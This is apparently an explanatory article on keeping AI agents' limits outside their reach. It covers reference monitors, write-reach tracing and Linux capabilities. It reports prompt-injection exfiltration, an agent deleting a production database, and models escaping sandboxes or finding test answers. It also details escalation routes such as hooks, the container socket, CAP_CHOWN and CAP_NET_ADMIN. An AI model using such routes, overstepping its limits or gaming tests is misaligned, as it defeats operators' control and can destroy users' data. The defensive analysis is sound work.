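# Keeping an AI agent's limits outside its own reach: mandatory access control, hypervisors and other separate privilege domains

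## What an agent's limit is, and what must enforce it

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as running commands, and carries them out through tools. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which takes in and produces text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) adopts Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The runtime, which is ordinary code around the model, combines the user's request, standing instructions and notes from earlier sessions into one text and sends it to the model. If the model's answer requests a tool, for example to open a file or run a command, the runtime executes the request and appends the output to the text. It then sends the longer text back to the model, and the process repeats until the model signals that the task is complete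 or the runtime reaches its maximum number of steps.

A person can decide not to act on a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may already have acted on its mistake by the time a person sees it.

To do anything useful, an agent needs rights that belong to somebody else, and delegating authority to it means letting it use those rights. For example, a shop owner who wants an agent to keep the prices on her website current might give it an account on the web server, a folder to work in and perhaps a key to her cloud provider. Developers often delegate all of their authority to agents on their own machines. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that run whatever the model outputs with the user's full authority, whether the model is following instructions from the user, a web page or a downloaded extension. The AI developer Anthropic, in *How we contain Claude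 across products*, treats it as an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions.

An agent's capability ceiling, or ceiling, is the most it is allowed to do, regardless of what it decides or what anyone tells it. For example, a shop's agent might be allowed to rewrite price pages but not to access the customer database. The ceiling matters most when the agent's own choices go wrong, which can happen in at least three ways.

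### Mistakes, misleading text and overreach

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent mistakenly deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, along with the backups, which were on the same storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, and was trying to fix a problem with credentials. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent used an access token that was meant for a limited function but had broad permissions.

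Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reprints the agent's later statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of itself after the event is weak evidence of why it acted as it did. The token's permissions were broad enough that the provider would have accepted the call whatever caused the agent to make it. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports a more ordinary mistake. A junction is a folder entry that points to another folder, so a deletion can remove files from somewhere other than where it appears to.

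An agent can also act on text that somebody wrote to mislead it. Current LLMs cannot reliably separate instructions from data, and prompt injection exploits this by planting instructions in material the agent will read. In one case Anthropic describes, a file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions, and the agent followed them by sending other files from the folder to an attacker's account. The misleading text may also come from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving a coding agent a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs.

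Security engineers have long called a program that uses its own rights to do somebody else's bidding a confused deputy. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, illustrates this with a hypothetical agent that has broad write access so that it can install software patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, using its own access to delete logs that the insider had no right to delete.

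An agent can also exceed its limit in pursuit of its task, without having misread anything or been attacked. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code) to finish a task, and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The company expects this risk to change as models improve, because more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise uptime that switches off security updates because they cause reboots.

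An agent might leak the shop's cloud key by accident, on a stranger's instructions, or by trying too hard to complete its task. These cases can be hard to tell apart from outside, but a good limit works without distinguishing them. If the key never enters the agent's environment, the agent cannot leak it in any of these ways.

### Limits on the model and limits on its environment

Developers restrain agents in two ways. Model-level limits influence what the model tends to do. They include training, written instructions, and classifiers, which are smaller models that flag bad requests or actions. Environment-level limits restrict what the agent can do, including which files it can open, which machines it can contact, and which keys it holds.

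Model-level limits have become good, but an attacker who can retry, or an agent that runs all day, will eventually reach the cases they miss. By Anthropic's own figures, attackers in a public benchmark of prompt injection succeeded against its model Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts. Over 100 attempts, with the attacker adapting each time, the figure rose to 5 or 6%. A classifier that approves or blocks the commands of Anthropic's coding agent misses about 17% of what the company calls overeager actions. Human approval has a similar weakness, since users of the same coding agent approved about 93% of the permission requests it showed them.

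Written rules are an even weaker barrier. The instruction files that Pirch and colleagues examined in four agents steer the model's output but enforce nothing, and later text can override them. PocketOS had such rules too, and the agent quoted one of them in its statement.

Model-level limits are still needed, because an environment-level limit cannot take an action's purpose into account. It can keep the patching agent away from payroll, but if the permissions cover the firewall logs, it will let the agent delete them. Li and colleagues similarly object that a sandbox around the whole agent adds no protection inside it, where the user's request and a stranger's web page still reach the same model. The model's training makes damage less likely, but only the environment can set a strict ceiling on it, one that holds even when the model's behaviour changes.

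### Processes, accounts and privilege

Most environment-level limits come from operating systems, and a few of their basic parts recur throughout the subject.

A process is a running program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each process its own memory and marks the process with the number of a user account. When one process starts another, the new process normally gets the same number. If the shop's agent runs under an account called webagent, so does every command it launches. If the owner had run the agent under her own account, the kernel would treat the agent's commands the same as hers.

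The processor keeps ordinary programs and the kernel apart. It runs programs in user mode, where it refuses instructions that would drive a device directly or change which memory a process can see. It runs the kernel in kernel mode, where those instructions work. A program in user mode that wants a file must therefore ask the kernel, by means of a system call. When webagent opens the price list, the processor switches to kernel mode, and the kernel checks the request and either opens the file or returns an error. (Ring 0, in the title of the paper by Li and colleagues, is another name for kernel mode. They use it as a metaphor for an agent with no privilege levels inside it; the agent's processes still run in user mode.)

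The most common check is of file permissions. Every file has an owner, and its permissions determine who may read it, write to it or run it. The owner may change these permissions, so this is called discretionary access control. If webagent owns a file that somebody has marked read-only, webagent can make it writable again without breaking any rule.

Root is the Unix account, with user ID 0, that ordinary permission checks do not restrict. Administrators need it for tasks such as installing software, and the sudo tool lets other accounts run chosen commands as root. An agent that may run any command through sudo can therefore bypass file permissions. Linux also divides root's powers into separate units called Linux capabilities (unrelated to an AI model's capabilities). Some of these are root-equivalent, meaning that a holder can use them to obtain all the others.

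Mandatory access control (MAC) adds rules that an administrator sets and the kernel enforces. Neither a file's owner nor a confined root process can change them. For example, a rule might prevent any process labeled "agent" from writing to the folder that holds the shop's security settings. The rule would still apply if the agent owned the folder or became root while keeping its label.

All of this relies on the kernel. A hypervisor is software that runs virtual machines and controls their memory and devices from beneath their kernels. The system inside a virtual machine is the guest, and the system that runs the virtual machine is the host. An agent that becomes root in a guest can rewrite every file there, but it cannot read a disk that the hypervisor never attached. In the first version of its desktop product Cowork, Anthropic put the agent in a virtual machine with six main isolation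 mechanisms. Two of them operate outside the guest's kernel and would still work if the agent became root in the guest, while the other four depend on the guest. A microVM is a slimmer virtual machine with its own kernel and very few emulated devices, designed to start fast and expose little.

A privilege domain is a part of a system with its own rights and memory, designed so that code in a less privileged part cannot alter it. The kernel and the hypervisor are both privilege domains. A separate machine can also serve as one, for example by running an egress proxy, a service that all outgoing traffic must pass through and that controls what may leave. The boundary around any of these domains can have flaws, so it still needs testing in practice.

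### Anderson's reference monitor

The standard test for an enforcing component comes from a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. A panel under contract to James P. Anderson's company did the study. Earlier defences had kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried about what it called the malicious user, who has legitimate access and can run any program he likes. An agent with a command line is in much the same position, whether or not it is malicious.

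*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) sets out the panel's answer, the reference monitor. This component checks every access by a program against a list of what the user behind that program may do. An outside authority decides what goes on the list. The list can be drawn as a matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or program that acts) and a column for each object (a file, device or program acted on). The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* still describes access control in terms of subjects, operations and objects. The shop's matrix might look like this.

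| | Price list | Web pages | Customer database | Permissions file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read | read, write | none | read |
| Administrator | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write |

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper proof, it must always be invoked, and it must be small enough to analyze and test with assurance that the analysis and tests are complete.

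A reference monitor must be invoked on every access, so checks that cover only some routes to a file are not enough. Li and colleagues found that three widely used coding agents had their access checks in individual tools, so a write blocked by the file tool could still go through the command line. *Kairos* (2026) describes a reference monitor for agents that runs on the host and is invoked on every input and output, because a monitor placed among the agent's tools can check only the actions the agent declares.

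The monitor must be small enough to examine, because otherwise nobody can vouch for it. Anderson's example was GCOS III, the operating system of a large Honeywell computer. It ran mostly with memory checks suspended, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too big to verify. All the hardware and software that must work correctly for the limit to hold is now called the trusted computing base. A language model is also hard to verify because of its size. Li and colleagues conclude that rules written in a prompt satisfy none of the three requirements, and that the monitor must be outside the model.

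That leaves tampering, which Anderson listed first. Suppose the shop's permissions are in a file in the agent's own folder, and the runtime checks the file before every action. The check always happens, and its code may be short and correct, but webagent owns the file. The agent's entry in the last column of the matrix has become "read, write", so it can rewrite the rest of its own row, including the entry for the customer database. The runtime would then enforce a list that the agent had written. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) says that nobody can guarantee the integrity of a mechanism that a program or a person can alter. It counts the representation of users' rights, and the programs that maintain it, among the security-sensitive parts of the system, so the permissions file is as much one of those parts as the code that reads it.

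Some current products fail in this way. Pirch and colleagues tried to manipulate the configuration of four popular open-source agents, mostly with recommended settings, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The attack worked on OpenClaw and IronClaw, even though IronClaw's developers had made security a main aim. It failed on Nanobot and on NemoClaw, which stores its configuration in a container image (a prepackaged file system) and bars the agent from changing it.

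An agent's write reach is everything it can alter, directly or through something else it can alter. For a limit to hold, the file that lists it, the code that checks that file, and whatever starts that code must all be outside the agent's write reach. Marking the file read-only isn't enough if the agent owns it, because a file's owner can undo that. Giving the file to another owner isn't enough either if the agent can still replace the program that reads it.

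## Tracing what an agent can change

To find out whether an agent can loosen its own limits, a defender writes the limits down, lists everything that enforces them, and checks whether the agent can change anything on the list. One example is a build agent, which compiles and tests a software team's code each time a developer changes it. The team lets it write to a workspace (the folder that holds the code), install third-party packages, run containers, and reach one package registry and one code repository. A container is a group of processes that sees its own file system and network but shares the host's kernel.

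The agent may not touch production credentials (the keys to the team's live systems), other files on the host, or its own policy. The agent submits its changes to the repository as proposals, and a developer reviews them on another machine before they go live.

The agent runs on a Linux server under an account called builder. Its runtime has all of builder's rights, but it starts the model's commands inside a sandbox where they can write to only four things. Six parts of the server enforce the ceiling:

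- The policy file lists the folders, commands and network addresses the agent may use.
- The runtime reads the policy file and sets up the sandbox.
- The builder account owns the policy file and the runtime, so anyone who can act as builder outside the sandbox can change both.
- The kernel carries out the sandbox's restrictions.
- The update service runs as root and installs new versions of the runtime and the kernel.
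- The administrator's login gives whoever holds it control of all the rest.

The update service and the administrator's login are easy to leave out, because neither takes part in an ordinary access check. But if the update service fetched new versions of the runtime from a folder the agent could write to, the agent could supply its own.

### The tracing procedure

The method is much older than AI agents. Baldwin's *Rule Based Analysis of Computer Security* (1987) described a program that checked Unix machines at MIT for configuration mistakes. Baldwin observed that an attacker rarely needs a process's rights directly, because it is enough to change something that controls the process, such as its program file, a script it runs or a folder it searches for commands. In his example, a staff group can write to the folder that holds the machine's start-up script. Root runs that script at boot,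 so every member of the group can become root. This doesn't require a software bug, and Baldwin pointed out that even an operating system certified to behave as specified can have such holes.

Applied to an agent, the procedure has four steps:

1. Start a set with everything the agent can write.
2. Go through the set as it stands. For each thing in it, add whatever runs, trusts or obeys that thing. If the thing is a program or an account, also add whatever it can write.
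3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing.
4. Look for an enforcing part in the set.

In symbols, let R₀ be what the agent can write, and let N(x) be everything that step 2 adds because of x. Each set Rₖ₊₁ is Rₖ together with N(x) for every x in Rₖ. The agent's write reach is the first Rₖ that equals Rₖ₊₁. The ceiling is safe from the agent only if that set contains no enforcing part.

The procedure always ends. Nothing leaves the set, and every round except the last adds at least one thing, so a list of 16 things takes at most 16 rounds. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) relies on the same property and expresses the procedure as logic rules for whole networks. It assumes that an attacker never loses one right by gaining another, so the analysis can collect facts without trying every order of events. Its reasoning engine took less than four seconds on a simulated network of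 1,000 machines.

A defender can also search backwards from an enforcing part to find what could change it, then what could change that. *NetKuang* (Zerkle and Levitt, 1996) extended Baldwin's checker to networks in this way and found weaknesses on production systems.

### Tracing the build agent

The build agent can initially write to four things: its workspace, the project settings, the package cache and the container-service socket. The project settings are a file inside the workspace, but they count separately because the runtime reads them to determine how to treat the project. The package cache holds copies of downloaded packages. The container-service socket is an endpoint that programs use to have a service start containers.

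| Round | What joins the set | Size of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Start | workspace, project settings, package cache, container-service socket | 4 |
| 1 | build and test programs, builder account, installed packages, container service | 8 |
| 2 | policy file, runtime, root account | 11 |
| 3 | kernel, update service, administrator's login, production credentials, other host files | 16 |
| 4 | nothing | 16 |

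Changes to the workspace and the cache can affect only programs that run inside the sandbox. Changes to the project settings can affect more, because the settings can contain hooks, which are commands that the runtime runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that hooks often run outside the sandbox. On this server they run with all of builder's rights, so an agent that can write a hook can act as builder in round 1 and rewrite the policy file and the runtime in round 2.

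The socket is worse because the container service runs as root and will attach any host folder to a container on request. Access to the service therefore amounts to root access. By round 3, the set contains all six enforcing parts, as well as the credentials and host files that the ceiling was meant to protect.

Now the team blocks the agent from writing to the project settings and removes its access to the socket. The block must also cover deleting or replacing the settings file, because the agent can still write to the folder that contains it. The second trace starts with the workspace and the package cache. Round 1 adds the build and test programs and the installed packages. Round 2 adds nothing, so the trace ends with four things, none of which enforces the agent's limits.

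Both changes are necessary, because the agent could still reach builder and the policy file through the settings if only the socket were removed, and could still reach root through the socket if only the settings were closed.

The agent still has to run containers, so a small helper program replaces the socket. It accepts the name of a test image from a fixed list and starts a container under an unprivileged account, with only the workspace attached. The agent can't ask the helper for anything else, so the helper stays out of the set. But the helper becomes a seventh enforcing part, and the agent must not be able to modify its program or its list of images.

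If the defender overlooks a relation between two parts, the trace will leave out some of what the agent can change. Suppose the update service saves bandwidth by installing from the agent's package cache. The cache then leads to the update service, the service leads to root, and the second trace fails as badly as the first. The cache itself has not changed, so the defender will notice the problem only by asking what else reads it.

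The trace also assumes that software works as designed. To see what a bug would do, a defender can add a hypothetical one and run the trace again. MulVAL does this with flaws in one or two programs at a time. If the build agent's test programs could exploit a kernel flaw, the set of things the agent can change would grow from four items to include every part that enforces its limits.

Ou and colleagues analysed part of a real network with 700 users and found that the administrators had to patch one flaw that outsiders could exploit. The administrators could leave three kernel flaws unpatched, because exploiting them required an account and only trusted users had accounts. That reasoning does not work for a machine that hosts an agent, because the agent can already run code there and may be following a stranger's instructions.

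### Why file permissions fail

File permissions alone could not protect the policy file from the build agent. Without the sandbox, the agent's commands would run as builder, and the agent could undo any permission the team set on the file, just as webagent could with the shop's. A coding agent that runs under a developer's own account can likewise undo the permissions on every file the developer owns.

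The kernel is working correctly when it lets an agent change permissions. Li and Tripunitara's *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* quotes a US government guide to discretionary access control, under which a program operating on a user's behalf may set permissions just as the user may. An agent is such a program. The kernel therefore treats the agent's change as the owner's own, and it cannot determine whether the developer wanted it.

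Making root the owner of the policy file is not enough if builder still owns the folder. Unix treats write access to a folder as permission to delete and create files in it, so the agent could delete root's file and create its own under the same name.

The agent could instead have its own account that owns none of the enforcing parts, and NVIDIA recommends a separate account where possible. This helps because the agent can no longer undo the permissions on files that belong to others. The owners of those files still can, though, and they make mistakes. About twice a month, Baldwin's checker found that somebody at MIT had changed a permission or a system table in a way that would have let untrusted users become root. He noted that people often create such holes by granting more access than they intended when trying to share one file. A limit that depends on file permissions therefore depends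 on everyone who owns a relevant file, and the defender would have to repeat the trace whenever one of them changed something.

### Settings that arrive with a project

An agent's project settings are usually stored in the repository with the code, so anyone who can add a file there can write them, not just the agent.

When a user opens a folder in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it asks whether the user trusts that folder. Anthropic says that between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers and users reported three vulnerabilities in which code ran before the user had answered. In the most direct case, a developer copies a repository to review a proposed change, and the repository's settings file contains a hook written by an attacker. Claude Code read project settings during startup, so it ran the hook before asking about trust.

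Each fix made Claude Code wait until the user has accepted the folder before it reads or runs any of the project's configuration. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and listening for local network connections with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, confirmed two patched Claude Code flaws of this kind in the US National Vulnerability Database. One, fixed in version 1.0.111, let a project's code run before the user accepted the folder. The other, fixed in version 2.0.65, could send a user's Anthropic keys to an attacker, also before the user accepted the folder.

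Waiting for the user's answer protects against a stranger's settings if the user looks at them before accepting, but not against an agent that edits the settings of a folder the user already trusts. To prevent such edits, NVIDIA treats it as mandatory that only the user can change the agent's configuration files, by hand. The agent must not be able to modify them, even inside its workspace, and the product must not offer the user a prompt to approve such a change. The rule covers hooks, instruction files and the commands that start an agent's tools. NVIDIA also wants the operating system to block writes outside the workspace, because some files there run automatically. A shell's start-up file, for example, runs the next time the user opens a terminal.

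Memory is harder to close off because an agent needs to write to it. Anthropic lists memory files, workspaces and the saved state of scheduled agents among the things an agent reloads each time it starts, so an instruction planted in any of them returns with every session. These files do not enforce any limits, so an agent's ability to write to them does not mean that the ceiling has failed. But they influence what the agent tries next, which is another reason to keep the enforcing parts out of its reach.

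### What an algorithm can decide

The trace deals with one machine and a fixed list of parts. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can determine, for every access-control system, whether a given right could ever reach someone who shouldn't have it as users pass rights to one another.

Their model has an access matrix, like the one Anderson's reference monitor checks, and a finite set of commands that change it. Each command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it performs a list of basic operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, a command might check that Sam owns a file and then enter "read" in Joe's cell for that file. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can enter it in a cell that did not contain it before.

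The proof builds a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of access rights. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, according to a table of moves. The proof represents each cell as a subject that owns the subject for the next cell. The symbol in a cell is represented by a right that the subject holds over itself, and another right of this kind marks the machine's position on the tape and its state. Each move becomes a command that tests for the old rights and enters the new ones. If the machine runs out of tape, the command creates a new subject.

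The right that stands for the machine's final state therefore leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it reaches its final state, so no algorithm can decide for every system whether a right leaks.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found and repaired two errors elsewhere in the original paper. The main result stands, and they extended it to the question a defender is most likely to ask, which is whether a particular subject can gain a particular right over a particular object.

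Some restrictions on the commands make the question decidable. If no command can create anything, it can be answered, but probably only in time that grows exponentially with the size of the system. It is also decidable if each command may perform only one operation, but that rules out ordinary systems, since even creating a Unix file and recording its owner takes two. Forbidding deletion is not enough by itself. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* reports that, without deletion, the question is still undecidable if commands may test for two rights, but decidable if they may test for only one.

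The question is easier to decide if the commands are fixed in advance. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, recounts that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented the take-grant model in 1976, the same year as the undecidability proof. In this model, the time needed to decide the question grows only in proportion to the system's size. The model represents a system as a graph, with an arrow from each subject to the things it has rights over. Bishop sets out the model's four rules.

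- **Take:** if x has the "take" right over y, x may acquire any right that y has over z.
- **Grant:** if x has the "grant" right over y, x may give y any right that x has over z.
- **Create:** a subject may create a new subject or object and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject may give up a right that it holds.

Suppose the build agent has the take right over a deployment agent, which can read the production credentials. Applying the take rule once gives the build agent the right to read them too. The build agent could also get this right if the deployment agent held the take right over it instead, because Bishop shows that rights can pass in either direction along a take or grant arrow if the two subjects cooperate. Subjects linked in this way form an island, and any right that one of them has, the others can obtain. A defender should therefore assume that two agents that might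 both follow an attacker's instructions will pool their rights if either can take from or grant to the other. The algorithm finds these routes even though subjects may create any number of new things.

An algorithm can decide whether ordinary file permissions are safe. Li and Tripunitara call the contrary belief a myth that comes from confusing discretionary access control with the much more general model of 1976. For an early and influential discretionary scheme, they give an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the system's size. Discretionary control is still a problem for agents because the system often turns out to be unsafe. An object's owner can grant rights over it to anyone, so any object with an untrustworthy owner is unsafe.

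These results are a reason to prefer a fixed policy, in which neither the agent nor anything in its write reach can add a right to the matrix. The defender then only has to read the agent's row of the matrix and run the trace, without predicting how rights might spread while the agent works. Harrison and colleagues concluded from their proof that designers would have to work with restricted or individual cases, and a fixed policy is about as restricted as a case can be. However, a fixed policy is inflexible. An agent that needs another permission in the middle of a task must stop or ask, and each approval prompt lets rights change again while the agent is running.

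Somebody must still be able to change the policy, and the trace has to include that person. Harrison and colleagues suggested deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before the analysis, reasoning that they would not misuse their rights. Li and Tripunitara objected that a trusted subject can still be an intermediary. The build agent's administrator may be honest, but if the agent can write a script that runs when the administrator logs in, it can act with the administrator's rights.

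A fixed policy also preserves its author's mistakes. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on execution security for coding agents and found that every enforcement mechanism in them depends on an honest policy author and that none addresses errors in writing the policy. If the build agent's policy listed the administrator's home folder as part of the workspace, the runtime and the kernel would enforce the policy as written. The trace would reveal the error in its first round if the team ran it again after the change.

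## Why dividing root's powers does not cap an agent

Suppose the build agent's team adds an installer to its product. The installer's tests have to change who owns certain files, which ordinarily only root can do, and the agent's sandbox does not allow it. To avoid running the tests as root, the team runs them outside the sandbox under a new account, tester, which owns nothing important and has just one of root's powers, the Linux capability CAP_CHOWN.

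The team has granted far more than it intended. The agent writes the tests, so it can write one that makes tester the owner of the policy file, and then change the policy. It could also become root by taking ownership of files that root relies on. CAP_CHOWN is one of 41 Linux capabilities, and many of the others also let a process become root.

### How Linux divides root

On a traditional Unix system, a program that needs any one of root's powers must have all of them. Kerrisk (2023), in *Linux Capabilities and Namespaces*, gives the example of a program that sets the system clock. It must run as root, so it can also bypass file permissions, and an attacker who takes control of it can do unlimited damage.

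Since version 2.2, released in 1999, Linux has divided root's powers into capabilities, each covering a group of privileged operations. A program that sets the system clock, for example, needs only CAP_SYS_TIME. According to the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*, the goal is to limit the damage from a compromised program, which should be able to do less harm with a few capabilities than it could running as root.

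The kernel keeps several sets of capabilities for each process (strictly, for each thread within it):

- The effective set contains the capabilities that the kernel looks for when the process attempts a privileged operation.
- The permitted set contains those that the process may add to its effective set. If the process drops one from its permitted set, it can regain it only by running a program that confers it.
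- The inheritable set contains those that the process can carry into a new program, provided that the program's file also lists them as inheritable.
- The bounding set limits what the process can gain from the file of a program it runs.

Linux 4.3 added an ambient set, which carries capabilities into ordinary programs whose files list none.

Since 2008, administrators have been able to attach capabilities to program files. When a process runs a program, the kernel works out the new permitted set from the process's sets (P) and the file's sets (F). Leaving out the ambient set, the rule is:

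new permitted = (P inheritable ∩ F inheritable) ∪ (F permitted ∩ P bounding)

Here ∩ keeps what two sets have in common, and ∪ combines them. When a root process runs a program, however, the kernel treats both of the file's sets as full, so the process gets every capability in either its inheritable or its bounding set.

Suppose an administrator puts CAP_SYS_TIME in the clock program's permitted set, and the inheritable sets are empty, as they usually are.

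| Who runs the clock program | Bounding set | New permitted set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | all 41 | CAP_SYS_TIME |
| Ordinary account | all except CAP_SYS_TIME | empty |
| Root | all 41 | all 41 |
| Root | all except CAP_SYS_TIME | the other 40 |

(In the second case the kernel may refuse to start the program at all. It does this if the file's capabilities are set to switch on automatically, because such a program might misbehave with less privilege than it expects.)

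Because user ID 0 itself gives a process capabilities, a root process that has dropped most of them normally gets them back by running another program, unless they are missing from its bounding set.

### Rights that lead to other rights

Right a leads to right b, written a → b, if someone who holds a can use it to obtain b. The chain of a, written C(a), contains a and every right reachable from it in one or more such steps. Granting a in effect grants all of C(a), because the holder can obtain the rest without asking.

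A capability that leads to root, directly or through other rights, is equivalent to root, however narrow its description. Its holder can use it to obtain root, and with it every right on the machine. Root already includes the capability, so both lead to the same set of rights. A defender can work out which rights a capability leads to in the same way as an agent's write reach, with rights in place of files.

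Some actions require two capabilities at once, so a defender who checked each capability alone would miss what they allow together. For example, according to Morgan and Kjeldaas in *linux/capability.h*, the kernel's own list of capabilities, a process needs both CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON to load a small tracing program into the kernel, and CAP_PERFMON then lets that program read any part of the kernel's memory.

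The argument works only if whoever holds a right can carry out any operation it covers, in any order, and nothing else on the machine blocks the steps. It also leaves out time, so a chain of steps that has to wait for an administrator to log in counts the same as one that takes a second.

### What the root-equivalent capabilities permit

Some capabilities let their holder change the kernel. CAP_SYS_MODULE, for example, lets a process load and unload kernel modules, code that runs as part of the kernel. Morgan and Kjeldaas annotate this capability "modify kernel without limit". The kernel makes all the checks, so a process that can change the kernel can remove any of them, including those for capabilities it lacks.

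Other capabilities give access to files that root relies on. The tester account's CAP_CHOWN lets it make "arbitrary changes" to file ownership, so it can take over root's programs and settings. Reading root's files is sometimes enough, because some contain credentials.

CAP_SETUID lets a process change its user ID to any other, including 0, which is root. CAP_SYS_PTRACE lets a process inspect and control processes that belong to other users. If one of those is running as root, the process that controls it has root's powers too.

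Finally, some capabilities let their holder grant more capabilities. An agent with CAP_SETFCAP can attach any capability to a program file, and the kernel then gives that capability to a process that runs the program, so the agent could in effect set its own permissions.

CAP_SYS_ADMIN spans several of these kinds. The Linux man-pages list about 30 groups of operations under it, from setting the machine's name to mounting file systems. Mounting lets the holder change what root's programs find at a given path. The capability also lets the holder suspend the system-call filter on a process it is debugging. Sandboxes often use such filters, so an agent with this capability might be able to lift the restrictions on another process without first becoming root.

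The manual page advises kernel developers not to put new features under CAP_SYS_ADMIN if they can avoid it, and says the capability can plausibly be called "the new root". Because so many privileged programs require it, administrators often have to grant it, and each grant permits every operation the capability covers.

### Spengler's survey

In 2011 Brad Spengler, the developer of a set of Linux security patches called grsecurity, published *False Boundaries and Arbitrary Code Execution*, a survey of every capability that existed at the time. For each capability, he considered whether an ordinary user who held only that one could become root.

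Spengler's current text lists 19 of the 35 capabilities as offering a route to full root. He marks three of these as situational, meaning that the route depends on how the machine is set up. He puts three more capabilities in a separate class because they are not fully equivalent to root but would very likely lead to it in practice. He knew of no route from the remaining 13. One of these, CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE, lets a program accept connections on the low-numbered ports that web and mail servers use. If the build agent's tests needed to start a web server on its usual port, the team could grant that capability with much less risk than granting CAP_CHOWN.

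The count changed as people responded. The Linux news site LWN reported 20 in *Spengler* (2011), and Spengler said in the discussion on LWN that his first version had listed 15. He added routes that readers sent him and moved some entries to the lesser class after objections. The survey therefore records only the routes that a few experts had found by then, and a capability without a known route may still have one.

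Spengler also checked which programs on his own machine needed capabilities after they had started, leaving out those that an administrator runs briefly. Although this was only one machine, the nine programs he found included ordinary services such as the login program, the web server, the mail server and the job scheduler. All nine needed at least one of the 19. An attacker who gained full control of any of them could therefore have become root even with root's powers divided, although Spengler noted that the privileged part of a well-designed service may not be exposed to the network.

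An agent may be able to remove a limit without gaining root. One of the three capabilities in Spengler's intermediate class is CAP_NET_ADMIN, which lets its holder administer the machine's firewall. If that firewall blocks an agent from contacting outside addresses, the agent can remove the block with CAP_NET_ADMIN alone. A defender has to check whether each capability lets the agent tamper with any component that enforces its limits, and a survey of routes to root covers only part of this.

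Linux now has 41 capabilities. Three of the six new ones, CAP_BPF, CAP_PERFMON and CAP_CHECKPOINT_RESTORE, cover operations that previously required CAP_SYS_ADMIN. CAP_CHECKPOINT_RESTORE, for example, lets programs that save a running process and restore it later choose the restored process's ID. According to its commit message in the Linux kernel source, it was added because people unwilling to grant CAP_SYS_ADMIN for this had been using helper programs that ran as root, or had even removed the check from the kernel.

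These splits let a program ask for less, but CAP_SYS_ADMIN still covers all three groups of operations for compatibility with older software, so an agent that holds it can still perform them all. Spengler's figure of 19 applies to 2011 kernels, and some of his routes relied on flaws or default settings of the time. But the manual page still lists loading kernel modules, changing file ownership, changing user ID and attaching capabilities to files as permitted operations, so those routes don't depend on old bugs.

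### Programs that run arbitrary code

Spengler's claim excluded machines that use capabilities as one part of a larger containment scheme, such as SELinux, a mandatory access control system that can confine even root. On such a machine, another part of the scheme may block a step in the chain.

As a remedy, Spengler also proposed stopping privileged programs from running arbitrary code. A mail server that holds CAP_SETUID uses it only in the ways its programmers wrote. To misuse it, an attacker must first make the server do something not in its code. PaX, a part of grsecurity, makes this harder by restricting which parts of a process's memory can hold code that runs. Spengler hoped to add hardened interpreters later, because an interpreter will run whatever script an attacker gives it.

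This remedy is not available for an agent with a command line, because the agent's job is to run arbitrary code, whatever command the model writes next, even without an attacker diverting it. The agent itself should not hold the capability. If a privileged operation is simple and fixed, the team can instead give the capability to a small separate program that the agent calls, as with the helper that starts test containers. That program must check its inputs carefully.

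Several commenters on LWN's *Spengler* thought he had been too harsh. They pointed out that many flaws give an attacker only one unintended operation, such as writing to a file of the attacker's choice. If the flawed program isn't running as root and has no capability that overrides file permissions, the kernel will block a write to the password file. The same flaw in a program that runs as root would let the attacker take over the machine.

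A commenter called PaX Team replied that the question was whether the holder of a capability could eventually do the same things as root. Others objected to the word "eventually" because some of Spengler's routes required waiting for an administrator to type a password. That might take days, and the route might never work on a machine where administrators log in with cryptographic keys. Spengler answered that real attackers are willing to wait, and that once one person publishes reusable code, others can easily follow a complicated route.

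The critics are right about ordinary services with limited flaws, but their point applies less to an agent following an attacker's instructions, because it can already run any command its account allows. Delay also offers little protection, since an agent may run all day and can write the code it needs. An agent may get past its limits even without an attacker, as Anthropic's models have left a sandbox simply to finish a task.

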